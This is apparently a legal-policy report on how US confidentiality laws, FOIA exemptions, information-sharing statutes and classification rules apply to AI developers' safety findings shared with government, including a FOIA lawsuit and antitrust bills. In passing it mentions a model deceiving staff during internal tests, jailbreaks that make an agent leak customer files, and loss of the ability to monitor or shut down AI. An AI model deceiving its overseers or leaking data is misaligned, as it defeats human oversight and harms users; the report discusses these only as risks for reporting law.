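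The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. A convicted employee faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. Since 1987, the federal appeals court in Washington has read the Act as covering at least everything that Exemption 4 covers, so officials usually cannot choose to release information that falls under the exemption.

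A developer must file a reverse FOIA suit before the agency releases the document, because winning later cannot make it secret again. The judge usually considers only the reasons and evidence the agency had when it decided, so a developer can lose the case by writing a careless objection letter. A company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, and the Act generally does not cover contractors' employees. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so laboratory staff should sign nondisclosure agreements before they see a developer's files.

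### What a CRADA adds

The statute behind CRADAs, the agreements for joint research with a federal laboratory, protects developers more than an ordinary nondisclosure agreement does. It forbids the government from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner through the joint work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, federal courts in Washington and Maine have accepted the statute as grounds for withholding records under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. The developer therefore does not depend only on Exemption 4.

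The CRADA statute can also protect results that the government produces. The laboratory may keep a result secret for up to five years after producing it, if the result would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had it come from the company. This helps protect CAISI's own measurements of an unreleased model, which are the main gap in Exemption 4's coverage.

The statute permits this protection but does not require it, so the developer should ask NIST to promise in the agreement to use it. The work must also be real research. A project to develop better ways of measuring hacking ability would probably qualify, but a routine test before release might not. Five years of protection is long enough for most test scores, though some training methods could stay valuable for longer.

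### The lawsuit over the early-access framework

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* is the leading test of how FOIA applies to the new US arrangements. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the early-access framework's text, participating companies and legal authority, and for Gold Eagle's terms, participants and legal authority. It sent the request to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, and asked all four to expedite it.

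ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited staff and resources for the search. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not answer the request for faster processing within the ten days the law allows. The science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies hand over the records by the end of the month, with a list explaining anything they withheld. The group said it wanted only the rules and terms around the classified tests and thresholds, not the tests or thresholds themselves. The complaint also quoted a White House official who had told reporters in August that the government would not necessarily publish documents just because they were unclassified.

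The science office soon produced 132 pages, but it had redacted nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed little beyond the names of two senior officials who took part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories:

- the framework's text;
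- records given to AI companies that disclose Gold Eagle's terms;
- the documents naming trusted partners;
- records showing the legal authority for both programmes.

In a letter on 30 October, ONCD replied to the narrower request for all four agencies, saying it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that ONCD withheld the records despite the September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter and describes the government's list of what it withheld.

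| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's case for withholding the draft order looks the strongest, because a draft that includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers is a typical Exemption 5 document. The government also cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, so its search apparently found no separate memo on that authority.

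The government's case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The August remark suggests that at least part of the text was unclassified when officials finished it, although an anonymous comment to a reporter would not decide the matter in court. Exemption 5 also fits poorly, because the document is finished and, according to Protect Democracy, officials shared it with selected AI companies. The government relies on the 2015 Act for Exemption 3, but it wrote the framework itself, and rules for reviewing models do not look much like information about a cyber threat. It also says it cannot separate any passage for release, which is hard to believe of ordinary rules such as how a company applies.

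The messages about trusted partners matter more to developers because they contain information that companies supplied. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD for national security purposes. Customer lists are a familiar type of confidential commercial information, so Exemption 4 is a reasonable claim. The claim would be weaker for any partner that has publicly announced its access, and for the government's reasons for approving a name.

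Despite the refusal, the list supports RANE's account that the government vetted OpenAI's partners and did not merely receive their names. It describes the trusted partners as cleared for access before a model's release, and the earliest message is from the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the public description does not name the companies and some messages may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which also went to selected partners in June.

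A developer should expect similar descriptions of its own documents if someone sues to obtain them. It should give the documents neutral titles, because a title like "Model X breaks hospital networks" would reveal the finding even if every page stayed secret.

The list contains nothing described as Gold Eagle's terms. Perhaps the agencies had given companies no written terms, or perhaps the search missed them.

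No court appears to have published a ruling on the exemptions, so the government's refusal is evidence that it will defend secrecy, but not that judges will agree. The case is also mostly about the government's own rules, so even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would not necessarily make a company's test results public.

### What these rules do not stop

FOIA does not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress. A committee can request or subpoena a developer's submission even if a journalist could not get it. The developer can ask the committee to keep the submission private but cannot block its disclosure, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in legislative proceedings.

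Courts can also order disclosure. Someone suing the government or the developer may demand documents as evidence, and a FOIA exemption alone does not justify refusing. The judge can order that only the lawyers and experts in the case see the documents. A developer should ask for such an order before its documents enter the public court file.

FOIA also does not control what agencies share with one another. Each agency that holds a copy of a document can receive its own FOIA requests, and its staff may know less about why the document is sensitive. Agencies often consult the office that first received a document, but a developer should require this in its agreement. The agreement should also cover sharing with inspectors general and other government auditors, as far as the law allows.

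Shared findings can also become public through a leak, although the Trade Secrets Act may deter federal employees from leaking them. Federal law protects many employees who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, so a developer cannot assume that every unwelcome disclosure is illegal.

### Testing the three documents

The developer's three documents have different weak points.

| Exemption | A: test scores | B: unpatched flaws | C: training method |
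|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only if officials classify the information | Only if officials classify the information | Only if officials classify the information |
| 3 | Good under a CRADA; other statutes may protect the NSA's copy | Possible under the 2015 Act | Good under a CRADA |
| 4 | Good for the developer's own unpublished scores; weak for CAISI's results | Uncertain | Strong |
| 5 | Officials' opinions about the scores only | Officials' discussion of the flaws only | Officials' discussion of the method only |

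Document A, the test scores, is well protected until the developer publishes similar scores. CAISI's own results are less protected, because a nondisclosure agreement cannot bring them within Exemption 4. If the testing includes real joint research, the developer should ask for a CRADA that covers those results for the full five years. Otherwise, it should ask CAISI to keep any passage that reveals the model's design separate from the scores, so that officials can identify what came from the company.

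Document B, the list of unpatched flaws, has the least certain protection. The flaws are in other firms' products, so a court might doubt that they are the AI developer's commercial information. The developer should therefore share the list through a channel that qualifies under the 2015 Act and keep its business information in a separate file. Most software makers will have issued patches before a slow agency answers a records request. Disclosure is more dangerous when the flaw is in hospital or factory equipment that takes years to replace.

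Document C, the training method, fits Exemption 4 almost perfectly, but releasing it by mistake would do the most lasting damage. Letting cleared specialists read it at the company's offices is safer than relying on any exemption. They should take as few notes as possible, and the developer should ask them to mark those notes as containing its trade secrets. The general warning about the method will be in CAISI's files, so the developer should mark that too and leave out any detail that would help a competitor work it out.

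## Statutes that protect voluntarily submitted hazard data

Congress has passed several laws to encourage companies to tell the government about dangers. These laws go further than the general exemptions in US FOIA, because most of them also limit how regulators and courts can use a report. Two of them, on critical infrastructure and cyber threats, could protect some AI findings today. The programmes for airlines and hospitals don't accept AI findings, but anyone drafting an AI law could learn from their decades of experience.

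| Law or programme | What it protects | Use by regulators | Use in lawsuits | Penalty for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure | Only to protect infrastructure or pursue crimes | Barred in civil cases if the company acted in good faith | Up to a year in prison, and dismissal |
| The 2015 Act | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | No enforcement against lawful activity | Nobody can sue over the sharing itself | Discipline by the agency |
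| Aviation safety reporting | Reports of mistakes and hazards | Little or no punishment for honest mistakes | Judges disagree | None of its own |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Hospitals' analyses of errors and near misses | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Civil fines |

### Critical infrastructure information

Private companies own much of America's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and after the attacks of September 2001 many were reluctant to describe its weak points to officials. The 2002 Act protects non-public information about the security of these systems, including vulnerabilities, past failures and planned repairs, if a company volunteers it to the Department of Homeland Security. CISA runs the scheme, called the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme.

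A company sends CISA the information with a statement asking for the Act's protection and a certificate that the submission qualifies. Protection begins provisionally when CISA receives the material. If staff accept it after checking it, they mark it so that only trained people with a need to know can see it. The document stays protected when CISA shares it with a state or city, and is exempt from that government's public-records law. Congress can still see it, and a regulator can still collect the same facts in some other way.

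The programme started slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2006 that the programme had received fewer than 300 submissions in about two years. Despite strong legal protection, companies were reluctant to submit information because they did not know what the government needed, how it would use the information or what they would get in return.

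An AI developer could use the programme to report a flaw in software that runs a power station. It would find it harder to report a model's test scores, because they concern the model rather than a particular piece of infrastructure. The Act also excludes information that a company submits as a basis for a licensing decision. If a court accepted the critics' view that the early-access framework is a licensing system in practice, reports made under it could lose the Act's protection. The order states that it creates no licence requirement, which would help the developer argue against that view.

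### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act covers cyber threat indicators, which are technical facts about attacks and weaknesses, and defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks a known attack. Companies can share both kinds of information with the government and with one another. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists four main protections: limits on liability, an exemption from US FOIA, an exemption from antitrust law (which restricts agreements between competitors) and restrictions on how regulators can use the information. Sharing also doesn't waive trade secret protection.

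Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. It can then submit the indicator to the Department of Homeland Security by email, a web form or an automated system. With a few exceptions, the protection from lawsuits applies only to reports that reach the government through the department's own process. The exemption from US FOIA also covers indicators that a company sends to another federal agency under the Act.

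It is unclear how these rules apply to Gold Eagle, which is based in the Treasury but which CISA helps run. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to ask a lawyer whether the Act fully covers what they do there. A developer should also ask CISA to confirm in writing that the portal it plans to use counts as part of the department's process.

Many people in government may see a report that is confidential under the Act, because the department must quickly pass indicators to other agencies, including the Defense, Commerce and Justice departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. This is sensible for the address of an attacking computer but risky for a detailed account of an unfixed flaw. Officials may also use indicators to investigate certain crimes, such as espionage and computer fraud. Regulators cannot use them to punish lawful activity, but can draw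 on them when writing cybersecurity rules.

The evidence on results is mixed. According to Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*, a 2025 GAO review found that policies and activities under the law had improved the sharing of threat information. In 2024, however, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One reason was that a large federal contributor stopped sending data because of security concerns. Legal protection did not change in those years, so the fall must have had other causes.

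### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

The Act is in force, but it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It originally ran for ten years and lapsed after 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported that Congress restored it on 12 November without changing its other provisions. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), and Congress revived it a few days later. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding law moved that date to 11 December.

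A long-term renewal has support in both parties. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill that would extend the Act through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and wants the renewal to include a ban on government attempts to restrict speech on social media. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to put the renewal in the annual defence bill instead.

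If the Act expires, one of its clauses will continue to protect information that companies shared while the law was in force. A developer with a list of flaws ready to send should therefore send it before 11 December and check the law's status before every later submission.

The uncertainty seems to have done only limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. AI developers are among the organisations deciding whether to do so, since many of their arrangements with the government are new.

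### Are the three documents cyber threat indicators?

The Act defines an indicator as information that is "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident has caused or could cause. A catch-all category covers other attributes of a cybersecurity threat.

Document B, the list of unpatched flaws, fits this definition well. Each flaw is a vulnerability, and code that exploits it is a method of attack. The word "necessary" limits what the developer can include, so the name of the unreleased model and the cost of the search would probably fall outside the Act. The developer's purpose in sharing the list must also be to protect computer systems, and it should state that purpose in a covering note that refers to the Act.

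Most of Document A, the test scores, would probably not qualify. The Act describes a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that could lead to unauthorised harm. A score shows what a model could do, but nobody has yet used the model to do it. A developer could argue that the score is an attribute of a future threat, but a court might find that reading too broad. If the tests revealed a new way to defeat a firewall, a description of that technique would qualify and would belong in Document B.

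Document C, the training method, is the poorest fit. It explains how to build a tool that could find vulnerabilities, but does not describe a vulnerability or an attack. A report that someone had stolen the method could count as an indicator, but the method itself still would not.

Some other AI findings are harder to classify. A report of a jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files should qualify, because the jailbreak defeats a security control. A report of one that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen may not, because no computer system is at risk. Distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model, is also hard to classify because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer licence or terms of service, and the accused company may say that this is all it did.

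Experts disagree about how much the Act's current wording covers. Daniel believes the definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would add distillation attacks to them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that the Act does not cover the current risks from AI. Daniel is probably right about cyberattacks that use AI, but Just Security's argument is better for biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

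### How aviation collects reports of mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier, pilots from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. Their airline had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

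The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system, but pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

The process is simple:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes a hazard or mistake to NASA.
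2. NASA's analysts read the report and can call the reporter with questions.
3. They return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, which serves as proof of filing.
4. They remove identifying details and add many of the reports to a public database.
5. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use safety reports submitted to NASA in enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a penalty for an accidental violation, even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The system rests mainly on FAA rules and an agreement with NASA. Its main safeguard against a leak is that NASA does not keep the reporter's name.

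Many airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs. An employee reports a problem to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The committee decides whether to accept the report and what should change. If it accepts the report, the employee normally faces no punishment. A separate federal law protects these reports from US FOIA requests. Protection in lawsuits is less certain. A federal judge in Florida recognised a limited privilege for such reports in 1997, but one in Kentucky refused in 2008.

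American aviation became much safer during these decades, but new technology and better training also contributed, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from reporting. In 2009, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that inconsistent use of the airlines' programmes left room for abuse and that the FAA was not making full use of the data.

Reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA already had data on more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years.

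Like NASA, CAISI has no power over the companies that report to it. But NASA is independent of the FAA, while CAISI belongs to the department that runs export controls. Hiding a reporter's identity would also be harder in AI, because perhaps only three companies could have trained a particular model, whereas thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake.

### What hospitals tell patient safety organisations

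The 2005 law instead keeps most of the information outside government. Hospitals send reports of errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, mostly private bodies approved by a federal health agency. Each organisation compares cases from its members and advises them on how to avoid a repeat. It can send anonymised data to a national network of databases.

To get protection, a hospital must prepare a report for such an organisation and send it there through an established internal system. Courts, regulators and people making public-records requests generally cannot obtain the report, with a narrow exception for evidence of a crime. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material can face a civil fine, originally up to $10,000 per violation.

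The original medical record has no such protection. A patient who sues can still find out which drug a nurse gave and when, but normally cannot get the hospital's later analysis of why the nurse chose the wrong one. Hospitals cannot use the law to avoid other duties. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2017 that the law did not protect reports that the state already required hospitals to keep.

In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 97% found it valuable, though this measures hospitals' opinions rather than injuries to patients. No complete public count of the reports exists, because not every patient safety organisation contributes to the national databases, and the inspector general found slow progress on those databases.

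An AI version of such a statute might let the Frontier Model Forum receive protected reports from its members. Companies would probably speak more freely to the Forum than to a regulator. But officials would get only general trends, which would not help them respond to a dangerous new model.

### What an AI statute would have to decide

A law for AI should define its scope by danger, because a list of technical categories would soon go out of date. It should cover serious findings about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, including test results from models that have caused no harm. It should protect the report and any analysis written for it, but courts and investigators should still be able to obtain the original logs and test records. The 2005 law similarly protects a hospital's analysis but not the patient's medical record.

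CAISI is the obvious main recipient, but the protection should also cover reports to the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department, so that a developer in a hurry does not lose it by choosing the wrong office. The protection should stay with the document when officials pass it on, as it does under the 2002 Act. Criminal penalties for leaks should apply to contractors as well as federal employees.

The hardest question is whether regulators may use a report against the developer that submitted it. Developers will want a promise that no agency can. But a complete ban would prevent officials from acting on a report that a model is extremely dangerous. A better rule would let agencies use a report to prevent serious harm, including by delaying a release, but not to fine the company for honest mistakes it reveals. Some developers would still withhold information, because a delay can cost them more than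 a fine.

Congress would also need to choose between two kinds of immunity. Under the 2015 Act, nobody can sue a company for sharing an indicator, but the company can still be liable for harm its product causes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes broader immunity, under which developers who choose to accept oversight by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from injury and damage claims when customers misuse their models. That could encourage better safety practices generally, but immunity for the act of reporting should be enough for developers to report a danger.

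A company that reports to a government on its own does not need antitrust protection, because it is not making an agreement with a competitor. Antitrust law becomes an issue when developers exchange findings with each other or agree to delay their models. For example, several companies might each be willing to give officials 90 days with a new model only if their rivals did the same.

The 2015 Act creates no duty to warn anyone or act on an indicator. For AI, Congress could require the recipient to acknowledge a report within a day, assign someone to it and record a decision within a fixed time. An inspector general could then check whether officials had ignored a warning. The Reagan airport collision is a good argument for this modest duty.

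The trouble with the 2015 Act suggests that the law's protections should not expire if Congress misses a deadline. AI changes quickly enough that the definitions will need revision, so the law could require a review every three years but stay in force until Congress replaces it.

### Proposals in Congress

No bill fully answers these questions. The proposal that has attracted the most attention is an antitrust exemption for companies that share information or assistance about risks from frontier models. The Law Reform Institute drafted it in May 2025, modelled on the exemption in the 2015 Act. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, supported the exemption but conceded that most safety cooperation might already be legal. Felstead worried that company lawyers would forbid it anyway because the rules were unclear. Federal agencies had withdrawn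 their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

Representative Bob Latta offered a version as an amendment in June 2026, as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* records. It covered exchanging information in order to coordinate delays. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with Latta and Representative George Whitesides, introduced a broader bill that would also protect agreements to delay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

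- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of the ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that could lead to any of these dangers;
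- unauthorised access that could lead to any of these dangers or that benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could share information about AI risks if they did so in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they met this test. A company that received information would need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for other purposes. Companies that wanted to delay a model together would first have to notify the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. The department could ask a court to stop them if the delay was likely to make AI risks worse overall. Price-fixing and dividing up a market would remain illegal.

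The bill would do little for a developer that wants to report to CAISI. Its main exemption covers sharing between two or more organisations outside the federal government. The bill would also exempt notices about joint delays from US FOIA, but the Justice Department could use them only to decide whether to go to court. If a notice described a new biological danger, the department apparently could not share the notice with people working on a defence. Congress could fix this by letting officials share it with a technical agency.

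Just Security argues for the bill, and its writers helped develop the earlier draft. Their best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole said that the forum's members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The members would benefit from an exemption, so his testimony is not neutral. But he identified a specific conversation that did not take place, which makes his testimony more persuasive than a general complaint about uncertainty.

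Opponents suspect that companies want the exemption to weaken competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration has called the companies' efforts to get a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These criticisms apply most strongly to joint delays, which could protect the leading companies from a faster rival, and much less to sharing a jailbreak or the signs of a distillation attack. Congress could pass the protection for sharing information and leave joint delays for later.

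The bill looks unlikely to pass in this Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but the exemption is not law. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. The antitrust agencies could issue guidance much sooner, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, but guidance would not stop private companies or states from suing.

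The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo independent audits, and would override state laws on AI models for three years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). It would also extend the 2015 Act through fiscal year 2035, ArcaMax reported. A House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such a requirement could bring in findings that companies would not volunteer even with legal protection.

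### Could protection hide misconduct?

The main objection to all these laws is that a company can use them to hide evidence. It could send a damaging document to a protected programme and then tell courts, regulators and journalists that the document is confidential. Senator Patrick Leahy made this criticism of the 2002 Act while Congress was debating it.

Santa Clara County, California, refused to release a digital map of its land to a group that campaigns for open government. The county submitted the map to the federal infrastructure programme and argued that the 2002 Act now protected it. In 2009 a state appeals court ruled that the Act restricts governments that receive such information from others, but does not let a submitter withhold its own copy.

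Supporters of these laws reply that the protected reports would not otherwise exist. If pilots stopped writing to NASA, the FAA would know less and would have no more evidence against them. The laws also leave investigators free to get the facts from other sources, and the aviation programmes exclude crimes and deliberate violations.

Outsiders may have less independent evidence of a hazard in AI than in aviation or medicine. After a plane crash, investigators have wreckage and radar records, and an injured patient has a medical file. When a developer's internal tests show that a model is deceiving staff, the developer may hold all the evidence. If a law protected the test records as well as the report, an outsider might never be able to prove what the developer knew.

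If OpenAI had told CAISI, under a new AI statute, about the irregular activity it noticed in May, officials might have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. That possibility is the best argument for such a law. But if the break-in had still happened, and the statute's protections had covered OpenAI's own logs, California would have found it much harder to show in court that the company had been warned.

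Congress can reduce this danger by denying protection to companies that lie in a report, knowingly continue the dangerous conduct, or submit a document only after someone has asked for it. The law should also keep every existing reporting duty in place and leave whistleblowers free to go to the authorities. Each of these limits would make the law a little less attractive to nervous developers, but this is acceptable because the limits would mostly deter developers with something to hide.

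## Sharing through classified channels

Some conversations between a developer and a government can take place only in a classified setting, such as those in which officials explain what they know about a foreign hacking unit or why a model's answer about a bomb would work. Classified records are also very hard to obtain under US FOIA. The drawback is that many of the developer's own staff will never see the results. Before choosing a classified channel, the developer should check whether the government can classify the finding at all.

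### The four conditions for classification

Presidents have written most of the rules on classification. The current ones are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. It appears to still be in force, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's September 2026 paper *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* links to it as the order that governs the system.

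Under the text in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official can classify information only if it meets four conditions:

1. The official has written authority to classify.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. It concerns a listed subject. These include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security.
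4. The official expects its disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The official then picks a level. Confidential is for information whose disclosure would cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

Many alarming AI findings would meet the conditions on subject and damage but fail the one on ownership. For example, cryptology is a listed subject, and the weaknesses that AI companies found in cryptography could clearly cause damage, but the companies found them on their own. Officials probably could not have classified the companies' notes under this order, which may help explain why the administration asked the companies to pause the work rather than requiring it.

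The word "control" is harder to apply because the order does not define it. Once a developer sends CAISI a report, the government controls its own copy and could probably classify that copy, but it would not control the original on the developer's servers. Before sending a report, the developer should ask whether the agency expects to classify it. The developer should also keep a dated original so that it can later prove the information was its own.

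The order also forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", or classifying anything to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. The research limit gives frontier developers little protection, because a training method that produces hacking ability is clearly related to national security. If officials significantly doubt that information needs to be classified, they should leave it unclassified, but a company cannot sue to enforce that rule. People with authorised access can challenge a classification inside the government and appeal to an interagency panel.

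A government contract can change whether a company's findings can be classified, because work done for the government meets the ownership condition. A contractor that produces something it believes needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Developers with defence contracts should therefore keep separate records of the research they fund themselves.

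### Nuclear information and patent applications

The government can impose secrecy on private information under two other laws. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, a category that covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it.

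The Energy Department applies the rule to people who have no government contract. In 2001 it classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that Silex, an Australian company, had developed privately. An AI developer could create Restricted Data by accident if a model under test gave a correct answer about the design of a weapon. Its staff might be unable to tell whether such an answer was correct, so they should isolate the log of it before they contact the Energy Department.

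Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows some patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor can claim compensation for losses the order causes, and breaking it can bring two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

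In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on a patent application for an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The government lifted the order within months, after protests. A developer can avoid these orders by keeping an invention as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

| | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act |
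|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | National security subjects on a list | Nuclear weapons and materials | Inventions in patent applications |
| Covers purely private work? | No | Yes, in the Energy Department's view | Yes |
| What makes it secret | An official's decision | The law itself, from creation | An order from the patent office |
| Usual duration | Up to 10 years, or 25 if sensitive for longer | Until the government declassifies it | One year, renewable |

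### Could Congress make AI research secret?

Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Only one court has directly considered whether the government can enforce secrecy from creation against a publisher. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together largely from public sources and interviews.

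In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge barred publication, reasoning that free speech did not protect information destructive enough to endanger life itself. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. No higher court ruled on the question, so the decision is weak authority for a new secrecy law. The case also shows that an injunction achieves little when other people can work out the same facts.

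In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat enforced classification of AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They add that labeling research secret does not by itself restrain anyone, so the constitutional problem arises when the government tries to enforce the label.

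They doubted that AI research would meet this test without hard evidence. When they wrote in September 2025, nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas the judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The government could make a stronger argument now. A working method for breaking encryption that banks still use might meet the test. A general training technique probably would not, because other people would have to spend a lot of money and make many choices before anyone was harmed.

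Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also warn that a company's research may get less protection than a university's. They think the amendment leaves more room for a law requiring approval before a model's release, provided that the law sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, allows court review and makes the government justify each refusal.

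A developer's staff lose most of these constitutional arguments once they sign the government's nondisclosure agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book he had not submitted for review, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. Before its cleared staff sign an agreement, a company should therefore negotiate what they may publish.

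### Classifying the three documents

Officials could not classify the developer's own copy of the test scores (Document A), because the developer produced them for itself. They could classify the results that CAISI or the NSA gets from testing the same model, so the developer might know its own scores but not be allowed to know the government's. If the government's results reveal something about a classified test, anyone who summarises them must copy the classification markings onto the summary.

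Document B, the list of unpatched flaws, is also private. But the order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals a new connection that needs protection. For example, the NSA might compare the list with the equipment on military networks and classify the resulting list of exposed bases. Classifying the flaws themselves would make little sense, because most of the engineers who could fix them have no clearance.

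Document C, the training method, cannot be classified under the executive order as long as the developer keeps it out of government contracts and joint research. Notes that NSA specialists take while reading it would be government records, so the NSA could classify them. The developer could keep using its method but might never learn what the specialists concluded. Applying for a patent on the method would risk a secrecy order.

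### How a company gets cleared

To receive classified information regularly, a company needs a facility clearance, the official approval of a company site for classified work. A company cannot apply by itself. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles most cases, and the Energy Department has its own system. The process usually goes like this:

1. An agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company and explains why it needs access.
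2. The company discloses its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income.
3. Its most senior manager and its security officers obtain personal clearances.
4. It signs a security agreement and accepts government inspections.
5. If it will keep classified material on site, it builds approved rooms and computer systems.

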